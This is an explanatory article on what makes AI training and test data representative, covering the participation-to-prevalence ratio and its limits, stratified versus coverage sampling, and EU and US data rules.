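# Representative data for AI systems: participation-to-prevalence ratios, stratified sampling and the limits of proportional balance

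## What does it mean for a dataset to be representative?

In artificial intelligence (AI), representative data are data that can stand in for the people or cases a system will serve. Representativeness matters both when developers train a model and when they test it. A model learns patterns from training data. A program that recognises skin cancer, for instance, learns from thousands of photographs that doctors have labelled. Poor training data can make the model worse. Developers then judge the model on test data, which they kept out of the training, and poor test data can make a bad model look good. A set of test data that many teams use to compare their models is called a benchmark.

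The target population of a model or a test result is the people or cases for which it has to hold. A subgroup, such as women or women over 65, is a part of that population whose members share one or more characteristics. A covariate is any recorded characteristic of a person or case, whether demographic (age, sex) or not (the make of the scanner that produced an image).

The simplest check of whether a dataset is representative compares each subgroup's share of the dataset with its share of the target population. If the two shares match for every subgroup, the dataset has proportional balance. The participation-to-prevalence ratio (PPR) measures the match for a subgroup by dividing its share of the dataset by its share of the target population. Real datasets can be far from proportional balance. Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*,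 counted the participants in two decades of genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants associated with particular diseases or traits. People of European ancestry made up 87.0 percent of the participants and an estimated 9.0 percent of the world's population. People of African ancestry made up 1.1 percent of the participants and an estimated 15.5 percent of the world's population.

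Researchers can compare a dataset with its target population using either marginal proportions, which count one characteristic at a time (women, or people over 65), or joint proportions, which count combinations (women over 65). A dataset can match the population on every marginal proportion and still have the wrong mix of combinations, or lack some of them. Statisticians describe these gaps using the terms support, the set of combinations that can occur, and overlap, the extent to which combinations common in the target population are also common in the dataset.

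### The senses of "representative"

Statisticians have argued over the meaning of "representative" for more than a century. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, begin their history in 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a survey of part of a population could replace a full count. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Kiaer wanted an "approximate miniature" of the country and tried two ways of getting one. In one survey, he picked people by arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of their surname, so that nobody's preferences could shape the choice. In another, he used census figures to set how many people each county should supply and relied on his field staff to visit rich, middling and poor households.

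Probability sampling grew out of selection by arbitrary rule. It selects people at random, with probabilities that the statistician knows but that need not be equal. Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper laid out much of the theory, preferred to define a representative *method* of sampling rather than a representative sample. His method allows a sample to include far more people from one region than its population warrants, because the statistician can correct for this afterwards with weights. Random selection does not guarantee that any particular sample will be balanced.

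A dataset is a miniature, by contrast, if every subgroup has the right share, regardless of how the records were collected. "Miniature" is an older term for proportional balance, which holds only for the covariates that someone thought to check. Chasalow and Levy call the perfect miniature impossible, because nobody can check every variable and all the joint proportions would have to match too.

A dataset has coverage if it contains every relevant kind of case, in any proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) call this sense of representativeness "Noah's Ark" in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. The name fits because the ark held every kind of animal, but not in proportion to how common each was.

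Finally, people call a sample representative when it is fit for a particular inference, meaning that a result found in the sample also holds in the target population. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, find a definition of this kind in recent medical writing. They think it is almost trivially right but gives researchers little help in finding such a sample.

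*Representative sampling*, a series of four papers by Kruskal and Mosteller published in 1979 and 1980, classifies the uses of the phrase inside and outside science. Some writers meant a miniature of the population, coverage of the population or the absence of selective forces. Others meant a typical or ideal case, used the phrase as a placeholder for a sampling method they described later, or simply meant that their data were good. The survey statistician Leslie Kish advised avoiding the term because it was disappearing from technical use, according to *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)*.

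Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced new datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference, and 32 more from ICCV 2021, a computer vision conference. They recorded every sense in which each paper treated its data as representative. Coverage, meaning that the data span the population's variety, appeared in 61 percent of the NeurIPS papers and 84 percent of the ICCV papers. The miniature, meaning that the data match the population's proportions, appeared in only 14 and 31 percent. So the people who build AI datasets mostly mean coverage, while a check on proportions tests for a miniature. Twelve papers called their data representative without supporting the claim. One team called its questions "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information" because they came from large Wikipedia passages.

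The two ideas also need different measures. The test for a miniature is the distance between the sample's distribution and the population's, and zero is a perfect score. For coverage, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measures of diversity such as Shannon entropy, C = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the sample in category i. Entropy is highest when all categories are the same size. If a population is 90 percent one group and 10 percent another, a faithful miniature has an entropy of 0.33 (with natural logarithms) and a half-and-half sample has 0.69, so improving a sample on one measure can make it worse on the other.

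### Miniature against coverage: an experiment

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tried both on American census data. They predicted working people's incomes from nine covariates, including age, education, hours worked, sex and race. They took 195,665 people in California, set aside a fifth for testing, and drew samples of 31,306 from the rest. They did this five times, setting aside a different fifth each time.

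To build the miniature, they split the data into 54 groups by age band, sex and race and drew at random from each group in proportion to its size. For coverage, they used density sampling and a determinantal point process. Density sampling is more likely to select people the further they are from their nearest neighbours in the data, so unusual people are selected more often. A determinantal point process favours sets of records that differ as much as possible from one another. They then fitted simple linear models to each sample, one type to predict income and another to predict whether it exceeded $50,000. To test fairness, they compared White people, who made up 62.2 percent of the California data, with Native Americans, who made up 0.9 percent.

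| Training sample | Squared error (log income) | Accuracy ($50,000 threshold) | White–Native American gap in high earners correctly identified | Entropy of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | 0.791 | 76.7% | 29.7 points | – |
| Miniature | 0.792 | 76.7% | 31.6 points | 1.18 |
| Density sample | 0.832 | 75.6% | 25.0 points | 1.82 |
| Determinantal sample | 0.799 | 76.3% | 29.4 points | 1.94 |

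The miniature had a fifth of the records but did almost exactly as well as the full data. It also closely matched the population on hours worked, a covariate not used to form the 54 groups, because records were drawn at random within each group. Density sampling raised the squared error by about 5 percent and narrowed the gap between the two groups to 25 points, which is still very wide. The determinantal sample had the most racial diversity, but its gap did not differ reliably from the miniature's, so a higher diversity score did not by itself make the model fairer.

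The ranking changed when Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the California models to the other states and Puerto Rico. The density sample gave the lower error in 41 of these places, with an average improvement of about 4 percent. Models trained on Massachusetts showed the same pattern. They conclude that a miniature suits a model that will serve the population the sample came from, where the aim is the lowest average error. Coverage is more suitable if the model will be used on other populations or must narrow the differences between groups.

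A linear model has one set of coefficients for everybody, so it must compromise between groups, and the mix of groups in the sample determines whose pattern has the most influence. A more flexible model might need to compromise less. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that these coverage techniques help a marginalised group only if its members look unusual in the data. If their recorded covariates are typical of the dataset, density sampling will pass over them.

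### The epidemiologists' dispute

Epidemiologists have disagreed about whether to seek representative samples. *Representation and generalizability in clinical research* restates the usual teaching that reliable conclusions depend on samples representative of the people to whom researchers will apply them. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) objected that researchers exalt representativeness "along with motherhood, apple pie and statistical significance". They conceded that opinion polls and public-health planning may need representative samples, but argued that science does not.

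Rothman (2014), in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, argues that pollsters need a representative sample because they extrapolate from it to a population, but scientists studying how nature works generally don't. Scientists try to keep everything except the factor of interest as constant as possible. Biologists, for example, choose mice with nearly identical genes and surroundings rather than a representative sample. When Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill studied smoking and death, they followed male British doctors, who had little in common with most of the world's smokers, and scientists still took the findings to apply widely.

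Rothman argues against representative samples even when an effect may differ between subgroups. He says a study of such differences needs people from across the whole range, spread evenly or in whatever way gives the most information, and that a sample that copies the population will do worse. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) defended this position against two critics, Stang and Jöckel, in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*. In Kruskal and Mosteller's terms, Rothman favours coverage of the population over a miniature of it.

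Most of the invited commentators agreed with Rothman's side, according to Sikorski and colleagues. The dissenters worried mainly about selection, because people who volunteer for a study differ from those who refuse in ways that can distort the relationships being studied. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability in an Era of Digital and Big Data*, gives the example of UK Biobank, a health study of over 500,000 people. Only 5.5 percent of those invited took part, and they were healthier and better educated than the country as a whole. When researchers reweighted the participants to resemble the population, nearly all the associations they examined between pairs of demographic variables shifted, and some changed sign. These shifts are weak evidence against Rothman, whose defence rests on studies that control for confounding variables. But Chiolero also cites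 substantial changes in genetic analyses meant to identify causes, which are harder to dismiss.

Sikorski and colleagues think that Rothman's argument conflates two purposes. Suppose a drug works much better in people with two particular traits, both rare. A sample that mirrors the population will give the right average effect for that population, but researchers will learn almost nothing from it about people with the traits. They can learn how the effect depends on the traits from a sample with plenty of such people, but its average will be wrong for the population. Researchers often do not know how common the traits are, but when they do, they can reweight the second sample to get both answers, and Sikorski and colleagues then prefer it outright.

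They therefore define a sample as representative for a given causal effect if the sample and the population have the same causal structure and the same distribution of the other causes that could alter the effect. The two may differ in every other respect. A dataset can meet this definition for one question and fail it for another, so calling it "representative" has no definite meaning without specifying what it represents and for which conclusion.

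The distinction carries over to AI fairly directly. An overall benchmark score is an average across cases, so it changes with the mix of cases, just as an estimate of diabetes prevalence changes with the mix of people sampled. *The ECOUTER methodology for stakeholder engagement in translational research* gives that estimate as an example where representativeness is crucial. Training is closer to science as Rothman describes it, because the model has to learn how an outcome depends on the covariates. For that it needs enough examples of each pattern, in whatever proportions.

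### Validity, equality and trust

People who call for representative data may have any of three goals. The most familiar is validity for the whole population, meaning that the accuracy developers measure should match the accuracy users get on average. A large sample does not guarantee this. Chiolero describes a survey of American Facebook users in early 2021 that collected 250,000 responses a week and overestimated COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points, while a carefully run online panel with about 1,000 responses a week came close to the official figure.

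Another goal is equal performance across subgroups. A model can fall short of this goal and still have high overall accuracy. If a subgroup makes up 1 percent of the population, a model that is wrong about every member loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy. Evaluators therefore compute the following measures separately for each subgroup.

- Sensitivity, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of people with a condition whom the model correctly flags.
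- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly clears.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk, so that of all the people with a predicted risk of 20 percent, about 20 percent have the condition.
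- Equalized odds holds when a prediction Ŷ does not depend on group A once the true outcome Y is known: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1, which means equal sensitivity and equal specificity in both groups.

Correct proportions do not guarantee equality on any of these. *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) examined five skin-cancer models trained on HAM10000, a widely used set of images from Austria and Australia. HAM10000 has roughly 20 images of lighter skin for each image of darker skin, which may well reflect the population it came from. On 167 images from a clinical collection in Bogotá, all five models had lower sensitivity for malignant lesions on darker skin, and a larger share of their alarms on darker skin were false. The test set is small, but its images of lighter and darker skin came from the same collection,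 so the move to Colombia does not readily explain the difference in performance.

The remaining goal is legitimacy, or trust, which is as much a political matter as a statistical one. People may accept a decision more readily when those who shaped it, or whose data shaped it, resemble them. Chasalow and Levy trace this to the old idea that representatives should be like the people they represent, which has always competed with other ideas, such as choosing representatives for their judgement or holding them to account. Calling data "representative" also lends authority that the speaker may not have earned. George Gallup presented his opinion polls in the 1930s and 1940s as a way to restore the "voice of the common man", though the polls had close ties to market research and served businesses, the press and political parties.

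A sample can even lose legitimacy as it becomes more statistically representative. From the 1860s, the United States Department of Agriculture estimated harvests with the help of volunteer crop reporters, farmers known for sound judgement and therefore unlike their neighbours. Their figures proved unreliable, and the department eventually turned to probability sampling. Chasalow and Levy point out that the change ended a long relationship between the farmers and the officials who used their reports. The farmers in the new samples were much more typical of American farmers, but they were less involved in the work and had no guarantee of a say in how the government used the numbers.

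## How is the participation-to-prevalence ratio calculated and read?

As a formula, the participation-to-prevalence ratio (PPR) is:

PPR = (subgroup's share of the dataset) / (subgroup's share of the target population)

If women make up 30 percent of the people in a heart-disease dataset and 40 percent of the people with heart disease, their PPR is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A PPR of 1 means the subgroup has its proportional share, and a PPR of 0 means the dataset contains nobody from that subgroup. By convention, researchers call a subgroup under-represented if its PPR is below 0.8, over-represented if it is above 1.2, and adequately represented in between.

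Doctors normally use "prevalence" for the proportion of a group who have a disease, but the PPR uses the proportion of people with the disease who belong to the group. That proportion is the group's size multiplied by the prevalence within it, divided by the total number of people with the disease. If Black people are 13 percent of a country's population and have a disease 1.7 times as often as everyone else, they make up (0.13 × 1.7) / (0.13 × 1.7 + 0.87), or about 20 percent, of the people with the disease.

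### Where the ratio and its limits came from

The ratio grew out of studies of who takes part in drug trials. Enrolment alone is hard to judge, because a trial that is 30 percent women may be about right for a disease that mostly affects men. In *Participation of women and sex analyses in late-phase clinical trials* (2013), Poon, Khanijow and colleagues therefore divided women's share of each trial population by their share of the people with the disease. They seem to have been the first to do this, and they called the result a participation to proportion ratio. They covered new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2007 to 2009. Women's ratio was at least 0.80 for 64 percent of the 50 conventional drugs and 91 percent of the 11 biologics, which are medicines derived from living organisms. Their abstract gives no upper limit for the ratio.

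The full band of 0.8 to 1.2 appears to date from *Participation of Women in Clinical Trials Supporting FDA Approval of Cardiovascular Drugs* (Scott, Unger and colleagues, 2018). Its lead author, Pamela Scott, worked in the FDA's Office of Women's Health, according to the medical news service MDedge. The abstract describes the band as "reflecting similar representation" and gives no reason for its limits. The study examined the trials behind 36 drug approvals from 2005 to 2015. Women's PPR was 0.5 to 0.6 for heart failure, 0.6 for coronary artery disease, 0.9 for hypertension and 1.4 for pulmonary arterial hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). The study also found little sign of clinically meaningful differences between the sexes in the drugs' benefits or harms, so the low ratios were not evidence that the drugs worked worse in women.

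Other researchers then applied the band more widely. *Participation of Black US Residents in Clinical Trials of 24 Cardiovascular Drugs* used the same limits for race instead of sex. Rivera, Magalong and colleagues (2025) later offered a justification in *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023*. They call the limits pragmatic and say that a margin of about 20 percent either way allows for sampling variability and normal demographic fluctuation. But sampling variability depends on how many people are in the dataset, so no fixed margin can allow for it. In *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023) studied a collection of medical images for AI. They call the band "somewhat ad hoc" and want research on what different PPRs mean in practice.

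The PPR band resembles a range that drug regulators use for another purpose, though the resemblance may be coincidental. *Sex Proportionality in Pre-clinical and Clinical Trials* explains that the European Medicines Agency accepts a generic drug as equivalent to the original if the ratio of the body's exposure to the two is between 0.8 and 1.25. These limits are symmetric as ratios, since 1.25 is 1/0.8. The PPR band is flawed by comparison because it stops at 1.2, which makes it slightly stricter about over-representation than under-representation.

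### What recent trial studies found

Rivera and colleagues applied the band to 1,079 trials of heart and metabolic disease with 1.4 million participants, of whom 41.0 percent were women. The median PPR for women was 0.66 in trials of coronary heart disease, 0.74 in trials of stroke and 1.44 in trials of obesity. By the usual convention, women were under-represented in the coronary heart disease and stroke trials. The median was 0.74 in trials sponsored by industry and 1.12 in trials run by universities, hospitals and other research institutes.

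The median PPR across trials can differ greatly from the PPR of all participants pooled. In the 44 trials of pulmonary hypertension, the median PPR for women was 1.30, which suggests over-representation, but the pooled PPR was 0.49. Women made up 27.7 percent of all participants in those trials and, according to Rivera and colleagues, 57 percent of patients with the disease. A few large trials with mostly male participants would produce this pattern. The same can happen when AI developers combine records from several hospitals, and the pooled PPR describes the data the model will learn from.

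Spiering, van Ommen and colleagues (2024), in *Underrepresentation of women in cardiovascular disease clinical trials*, used the 0.8 to 1.2 band as a pass mark. They included only drug trials with evocative acronyms because they were studying whether masculine-sounding trial names deter women, which they seem not to. Women's PPR was below 0.8 in 91 of the 148 trials and above 1.2 in none. The proportion of trials that passed fell from 50.0 percent of those published between 1992 and 2008 to 31.6 percent of those published between 2019 and 2022, though this trend could be due to chance. A pass mark discards information about the size of the shortfall, because a trial with a PPR of 0.79 fails just as one with a PPR of 0.3 does.

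### The choice of denominator

The PPR depends heavily on the population used for the denominator. If 15 percent of a dataset's records come from Black patients and 20 percent of the people with the disease are Black, the PPR for Black patients is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, and they are under-represented. If the analyst uses the census instead, and 13 percent of the country is Black, the same dataset gives a PPR of 0.15 / 0.13 = 1.15, which is adequate.

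A study reported by Medical Xpress (2023) used the census in this way, comparing participants in trials for cancers of the womb lining, ovary and cervix with the US population. Black women were adequately represented or over-represented in the trials for two of the three cancers, with PPRs of at least 1.1. But the study also found that, among 562,592 patients, the odds of joining a trial were 30 percent lower for Black women than for White women. The census comparison can hide such a gap when a group makes up a larger share of patients than of the population.

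For this reason, officials at the US National Institutes of Health have long been wary of using census shares as a benchmark. They said in a General Accounting Office report, reproduced by Men's Health Network, that the right number of women or minority participants depends on the scientific question and on how common the condition is in each group. Some studies would need a higher proportion of minority participants than the census share, and others could manage with a lower one.

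Even with patients as the denominator, the PPR depends on which estimate of who has the disease is used. Rivera and colleagues put women at 65 percent of Americans with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) or other arrhythmias. *Participation of women in clinical studies of atrial fibrillation* (Khalilian Ekrami, Baron and colleagues, 2024) puts them at 40 percent of Dutch people with atrial fibrillation. Women were 41.7 percent of the participants in Rivera's arrhythmia trials, so their pooled PPR is 0.64 with the American figure and 1.04 with the Dutch one. Some of the difference between the estimates may be real, since the countries and definitions differ, but it is large enough to reverse the conclusion about whether women were underrepresented.

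The estimates can also be systematically wrong. Zaaijer and Groen (2026), in *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*, point out that records of a disease depend on who sees a doctor and whom the doctor diagnoses. If doctors learned to recognise a disease from its symptoms in men, they will miss cases in women, and women's recorded share of patients will be too low. A trial can then match the records exactly and still have too few women. Women's recorded share can also be too high if they see doctors more often than men and so have more of their cases recorded.

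Analysts must also choose whether the denominator counts existing cases or new ones. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* uses an enrolment incidence ratio, which is based on new cases of cancer. The two denominators differ if one group survives longer after diagnosis, because its members then make up a larger share of existing cases than of new ones. New cases are probably the better comparison for a tool that helps doctors make a first diagnosis, and existing cases for one that monitors people already under treatment.

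The PPR also depends on whether the numerator counts the people screened or the people enrolled. Khalilian Ekrami and colleagues reported an overall PPR for women of 1.05 in eight studies at a hospital in Groningen, or 1.09 when they compared the studies with the hospital's own patients. Both figures describe the 1,739 people whom staff screened, of whom 41.5 percent were women. Only 161 people enrolled, and 57 of them were women, which gives a PPR of about 0.89 against the Dutch population. This lower figure is still within the band, and it describes the people who supplied the evidence. Among those screened, the PPR also varied widely by age, from 2.28 for women in their forties to 0.84 for women over 90.

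### Sampling error

A PPR from a small sample is imprecise. In the example above, suppose the dataset has 200 records, 30 of them from Black patients. The standard error of the 15 percent share is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 20 percent. Dividing both ends by 20 percent, the Black share of the patient population, gives a PPR between about 0.5 and 1.0, so the data are consistent with anything from severe under-representation to perfect balance.

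Appelbaum, Virk and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 trials of surgery for glaucoma and cataracts in *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery*. Women's PPR was 1.00. Among trials that reported race, Black participants had a PPR of 0.44, since they were 10.0 percent of the participants and an estimated 22.9 percent of American glaucoma patients. In trials sponsored by universities and medical centres, however, their PPR was 1.25, which Appelbaum and colleagues call over-representation. That figure comes from 38 Black participants among about 132 people. A simple 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.6, so these trials may well have been balanced.

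Some researchers now publish intervals with their ratios. *Representational Disparities in the Enrollment of Parkinson's Disease Clinical Trials* reports a PPR of 0.76 for women in one category of trial, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.91, so it is unclear whether they were under-represented. But some published intervals are wrong. Khalilian Ekrami and colleagues give 1.05 to 1.06 for their overall PPR, which is too narrow for a sample of 1,739 people. The usual formula gives about 0.99 to 1.11, before allowing for any error in the national figures.

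Zaaijer and Groen used a statistical test instead of the band. For each of 191 groups of trial participants, they checked whether women's share of the participants differed from their share of the patients by more than chance would explain. In 43.5 percent of the groups it did not. Women were over-represented in 23 percent and under-represented in 33.5 percent. Unlike the band, the test takes sample size into account, but as a result even a trivial difference is statistically significant in a very large dataset, and a serious shortage can go undetected in a small one. A PPR with its interval shows both the size of the gap and the uncertainty.

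Even perfectly random sampling often fails the band if a group is small. A group that makes up 2 percent of the population will supply 20 people, on average, in a random sample of 1,000. The band allows 16 to 24. By chance alone, about three samples in ten will fall outside it. To bring that down to one in twenty, the margin of error has to equal a fifth of the group's share q:

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n) = 0.2q, so n ≈ 96(1 − q)/q

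A dataset needs about 400 records in total if the group is 20 percent of the population, and about 4,700 if the group is 2 percent.

All this treats the records as a sample from a larger process, such as a hospital's recruitment. A developer needs the interval to judge whether a hospital tends to leave some patients out, but not to describe what is in the training data. The composition of a finished dataset is a count and has no sampling error, which is why Whitney and colleagues calculated no significance tests for their images.

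### Oddities of a ratio

The same imbalance can put one group inside the band and another outside it. Suppose women are 60 percent of patients and 48 percent of the data. Their PPR is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80, which is adequate. Men are 40 percent of patients and 52 percent of the data, so their PPR is 1.30 and they are over-represented. If a group is a share q of the population and has a PPR of r, everyone else has a PPR of (1 − rq)/(1 − q). A given change in a group's PPR therefore changes everyone else's more when the group is larger.

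A dataset can leave out a minority completely while the majority's ratio barely changes. Zaaijer and Groen describe two osteoporosis trials that enrolled only women, although men have about 18 percent of cases. Women's PPR was 1.00 / 0.82 = 1.22, just above the band, and men's was 0. A group's PPR cannot exceed 1/q, so a group that makes up 85 percent of the population cannot go above 1.18 and would count as adequately represented even if it supplied every record. Analysts should therefore calculate the PPR for every group, including those they don't expect to be underrepresented.

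The band does not account for absolute numbers, which is a problem for small groups. A group that is 2 percent of the population falls within the band with only 16 people in a dataset of 1,000. If all 16 had the disease and a model detected it in 12 of them, the estimated sensitivity would be 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 50 to 90 percent. That interval is too wide to show whether the model works for the group. A dataset of 100,000 with 1,600 people from the group would have the same PPR of 0.80 but be far more useful.

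Ratios also make overrepresentation look larger than equally severe underrepresentation. In the genetic studies that Wang and colleagues counted, people of European ancestry have a PPR of about 9.7 and people of African ancestry about 0.07. The first number is much further from 1, but the shortage is more extreme, since people of African ancestry have about a fourteenth of their proportional share. Taking logarithms of the ratios removes this distortion.

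### Measures of the whole distribution

A PPR describes one group at a time, and a table of PPRs for ten age bands or fifty countries is hard to take in. Statisticians have several measures of how far one whole distribution is from another. The simplest is the total variation distance. If pᵢ is category i's share of the dataset and qᵢ its share of the population,

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This is the fraction of the dataset that would have to move to other categories to match the population exactly. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the dataset and the population have no category in common.

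Whitney and colleagues prefer the Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD), which comes from information theory. It compares the dataset's distribution S and the population's distribution T with their average, M = (S + T)/2:

JSD = √(½ Σ S log₂(S/M) + ½ Σ T log₂(T/M))

Each sum runs over the categories and measures how poorly the average describes one of the two distributions. With base-2 logarithms, the distance also ranges from 0 to 1. The measures can disagree about which dataset is worse, as three simple cases show.

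| Case | PPRs | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are 60% of patients, 48% of data | Women 0.80, men 1.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Black people are 20% of patients, 15% of data | Black 0.75, others 1.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A group that is 2% of patients is missing from the data | Group 0, others 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The dataset that leaves out a whole group scores best of the three on total variation distance. The Jensen–Shannon distance is more sensitive to the missing group and gives the first and last cases about equally bad scores. Neither number shows which group is short of data, so Whitney and colleagues recommend using PPRs as well.

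They tried the distance on a public collection of medical images from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, set up to help developers build AI for COVID-19. By August 2022 it covered more than 40,000 patients. They compared all the patients with the US census, and those who had COVID-19 with the national count of cases. For ethnicity, the match with the census was much closer than the match with the case count. But more than 40 percent of the national case records did not state ethnicity, and "not reported" counted as a category, so the weaker match does not mean the collection had the wrong COVID-19 patients. Their calculation also included only the categories present in both distributions, so it would ignore a group that was missing altogether, though the formula itself can handle one.

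Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, score how well a survey represents the world's population as 1 − total variation distance, so a higher score is better. They applied the index to seven rounds of Global Dialogues, a survey of public attitudes to AI with about 1,000 people in each round. The average score was 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. The same survey can therefore score very well or very poorly, depending on how finely the population is divided.

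Part of that decline was unavoidable, because Hadfield and Konya's benchmark has 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age, and 1,000 people cannot fill them all. They simulated the best possible samples of that size, which scored 0.79 on average, so the survey achieved about 43 percent of that score. They label scores from 0.8 to 1.0 "excellent", which an ideal sample of 1,000 would narrowly miss. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of categories and the best achievable score for that sample size. They also propose a diversity score, which is the proportion of sufficiently large categories with at least one person in the sample. This is closer to a measure of coverage than of proportional balance.

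Total variation distance is the same for a surplus and a shortage of equal size, but a shortage is usually worse. Analysts can give surplus records less weight with little harm. Giving a few scarce records more weight also magnifies whatever is unusual about those few people, and no weight can replace a group that is absent. Hadfield and Konya therefore advise also reporting the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision.

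Like the PPR, these distances depend on the choice of benchmark population and categories. Hadfield and Konya count every person in the world equally, but accept that a survey on climate adaptation might reasonably give more weight to vulnerable countries. *Quantification of Age and Sex Ratio Differences between Trial and Target Population* avoids age bands by comparing the average age of participants with that of patients, though two groups can have the same average and very different spreads. Neither the PPR nor these distances can show whether participants are unusual for their category. Hadfield and Konya note that a survey with a high score can still be biased if the people who answer it differ from others of the same age, gender and country.

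### What an AI developer can learn from a PPR

A PPR is easy to calculate and needs no trained model, so developers can use it while there is still time to collect more data. Khalilian Ekrami and colleagues suggest using it to set recruitment targets before a study begins, and keeping a log of everyone screened to see where people drop out. Developers could similarly calculate the PPR at each stage of building a dataset. If a group's PPR is 1.0 among the scans a hospital supplies and 0.7 after the team discards blurred images and incomplete records, the group became underrepresented during cleaning.

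Duke University's *The Participation-to-Prevalence Ratio (PPR)* notes that the ratio covers only one characteristic at a time and needs prevalence figures that may not exist. An analyst can calculate it for combinations such as Black women over 65, but good separate ratios for race, sex and age do not show that the data includes those women. A PPR of 1 also does not show that a group has enough records for a model to learn from, that doctors labelled its cases correctly, or that the model will be as accurate for it as for other groups. The ratio is especially misleading when diagnosis is poor. If doctors often miss a disease in women, the missed cases are left out of the prevalence figures and labelled as healthy in the training data, so the PPR looks fine while the model learns to miss the disease in women too.

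Developers of diagnostic tools should also calculate the ratio separately for people with and without the disease, because sensitivity is measured only in people who have it and specificity only in people who don't. For example, a group might make up 20 percent of both the patients with cancer and the healthy people who get scanned. If a dataset has 1,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer, and this group supplies 195 of the healthy scans and 5 of the cancer scans, it supplies 200 scans in total. Its PPR is then 1.0 for the whole dataset but 0.25 among the scans that show cancer.

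## What do rules require, and how closely do AI datasets match their populations?

European and American rules on AI data, like the main voluntary standards, call for "representative" data and leave developers to decide what that word means for their product. They usually don't set a number, and none of them uses the 0.8 to 1.2 band for the PPR.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Its Article 10 covers the data used to train, tune and test "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. The training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete, given the system's purpose. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people on whom the system will be used, and suit the geographical,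 behavioural and functional setting in which it will be used.

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal required data to be representative, free of errors and complete, without qualification. Critics objected that no dataset could comply. The final text is less strict, requiring "sufficiently representative" data without defining "sufficiently". Article 10 also obliges developers to look for biases and gaps in their data and address them, which sometimes means collecting more records from a small group than its share of the population would warrant. Reading the article's phrase "appropriate statistical properties" as a call for proportional balance therefore fits poorly with its other requirements. A combination of datasets can meet the standard, so a developer could add a supplement of rare cases to an ordinary sample. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must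 describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

None of these requirements is binding yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives developers until 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. These are mostly AI components of products already covered by EU safety law, which included medical devices when the Act was passed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. According to Mills, the data-governance duties have not changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more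 cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took on one standard on dataset quality and governance and another on managing bias. Neither was ready when the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and the lack of standards was one of its main reasons.

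### American rules

In the United States, the FDA decides which AI medical devices may be sold. In 2021 it and its Canadian and British counterparts endorsed ten principles of good machine learning practice, including that datasets should represent the intended patients. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that asks manufacturers to explain how their data represent the people the device is for and to report how well the device performs in different subgroups. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) still described the guidance as a draft in February 2026. FDA guidance is advisory even in its final form, but manufacturers who ignore it can expect questions from the agency.

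In *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*, FDA staff also propose a working definition of transparency that includes the sources and demographics of the data used to develop and test a device. But in AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*, a researcher named Chen says it is unknown whether the recommended practices "have actually been enforced".

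A separate federal rule covers the software in which American hospitals keep patient records. Since January 2025, developers who want government certification for that software have had to give users information about the predictive models they supply with it. This includes who was excluded from the training data, how representative the data were by characteristics such as race, ethnicity, sex and age, and how relevant the data are to the setting where the model will run. A developer can comply even if the data are very unrepresentative, as long as it describes them accurately. In December 2025 the office responsible for the rule proposed to repeal these disclosure requirements, so they may no longer be in force.

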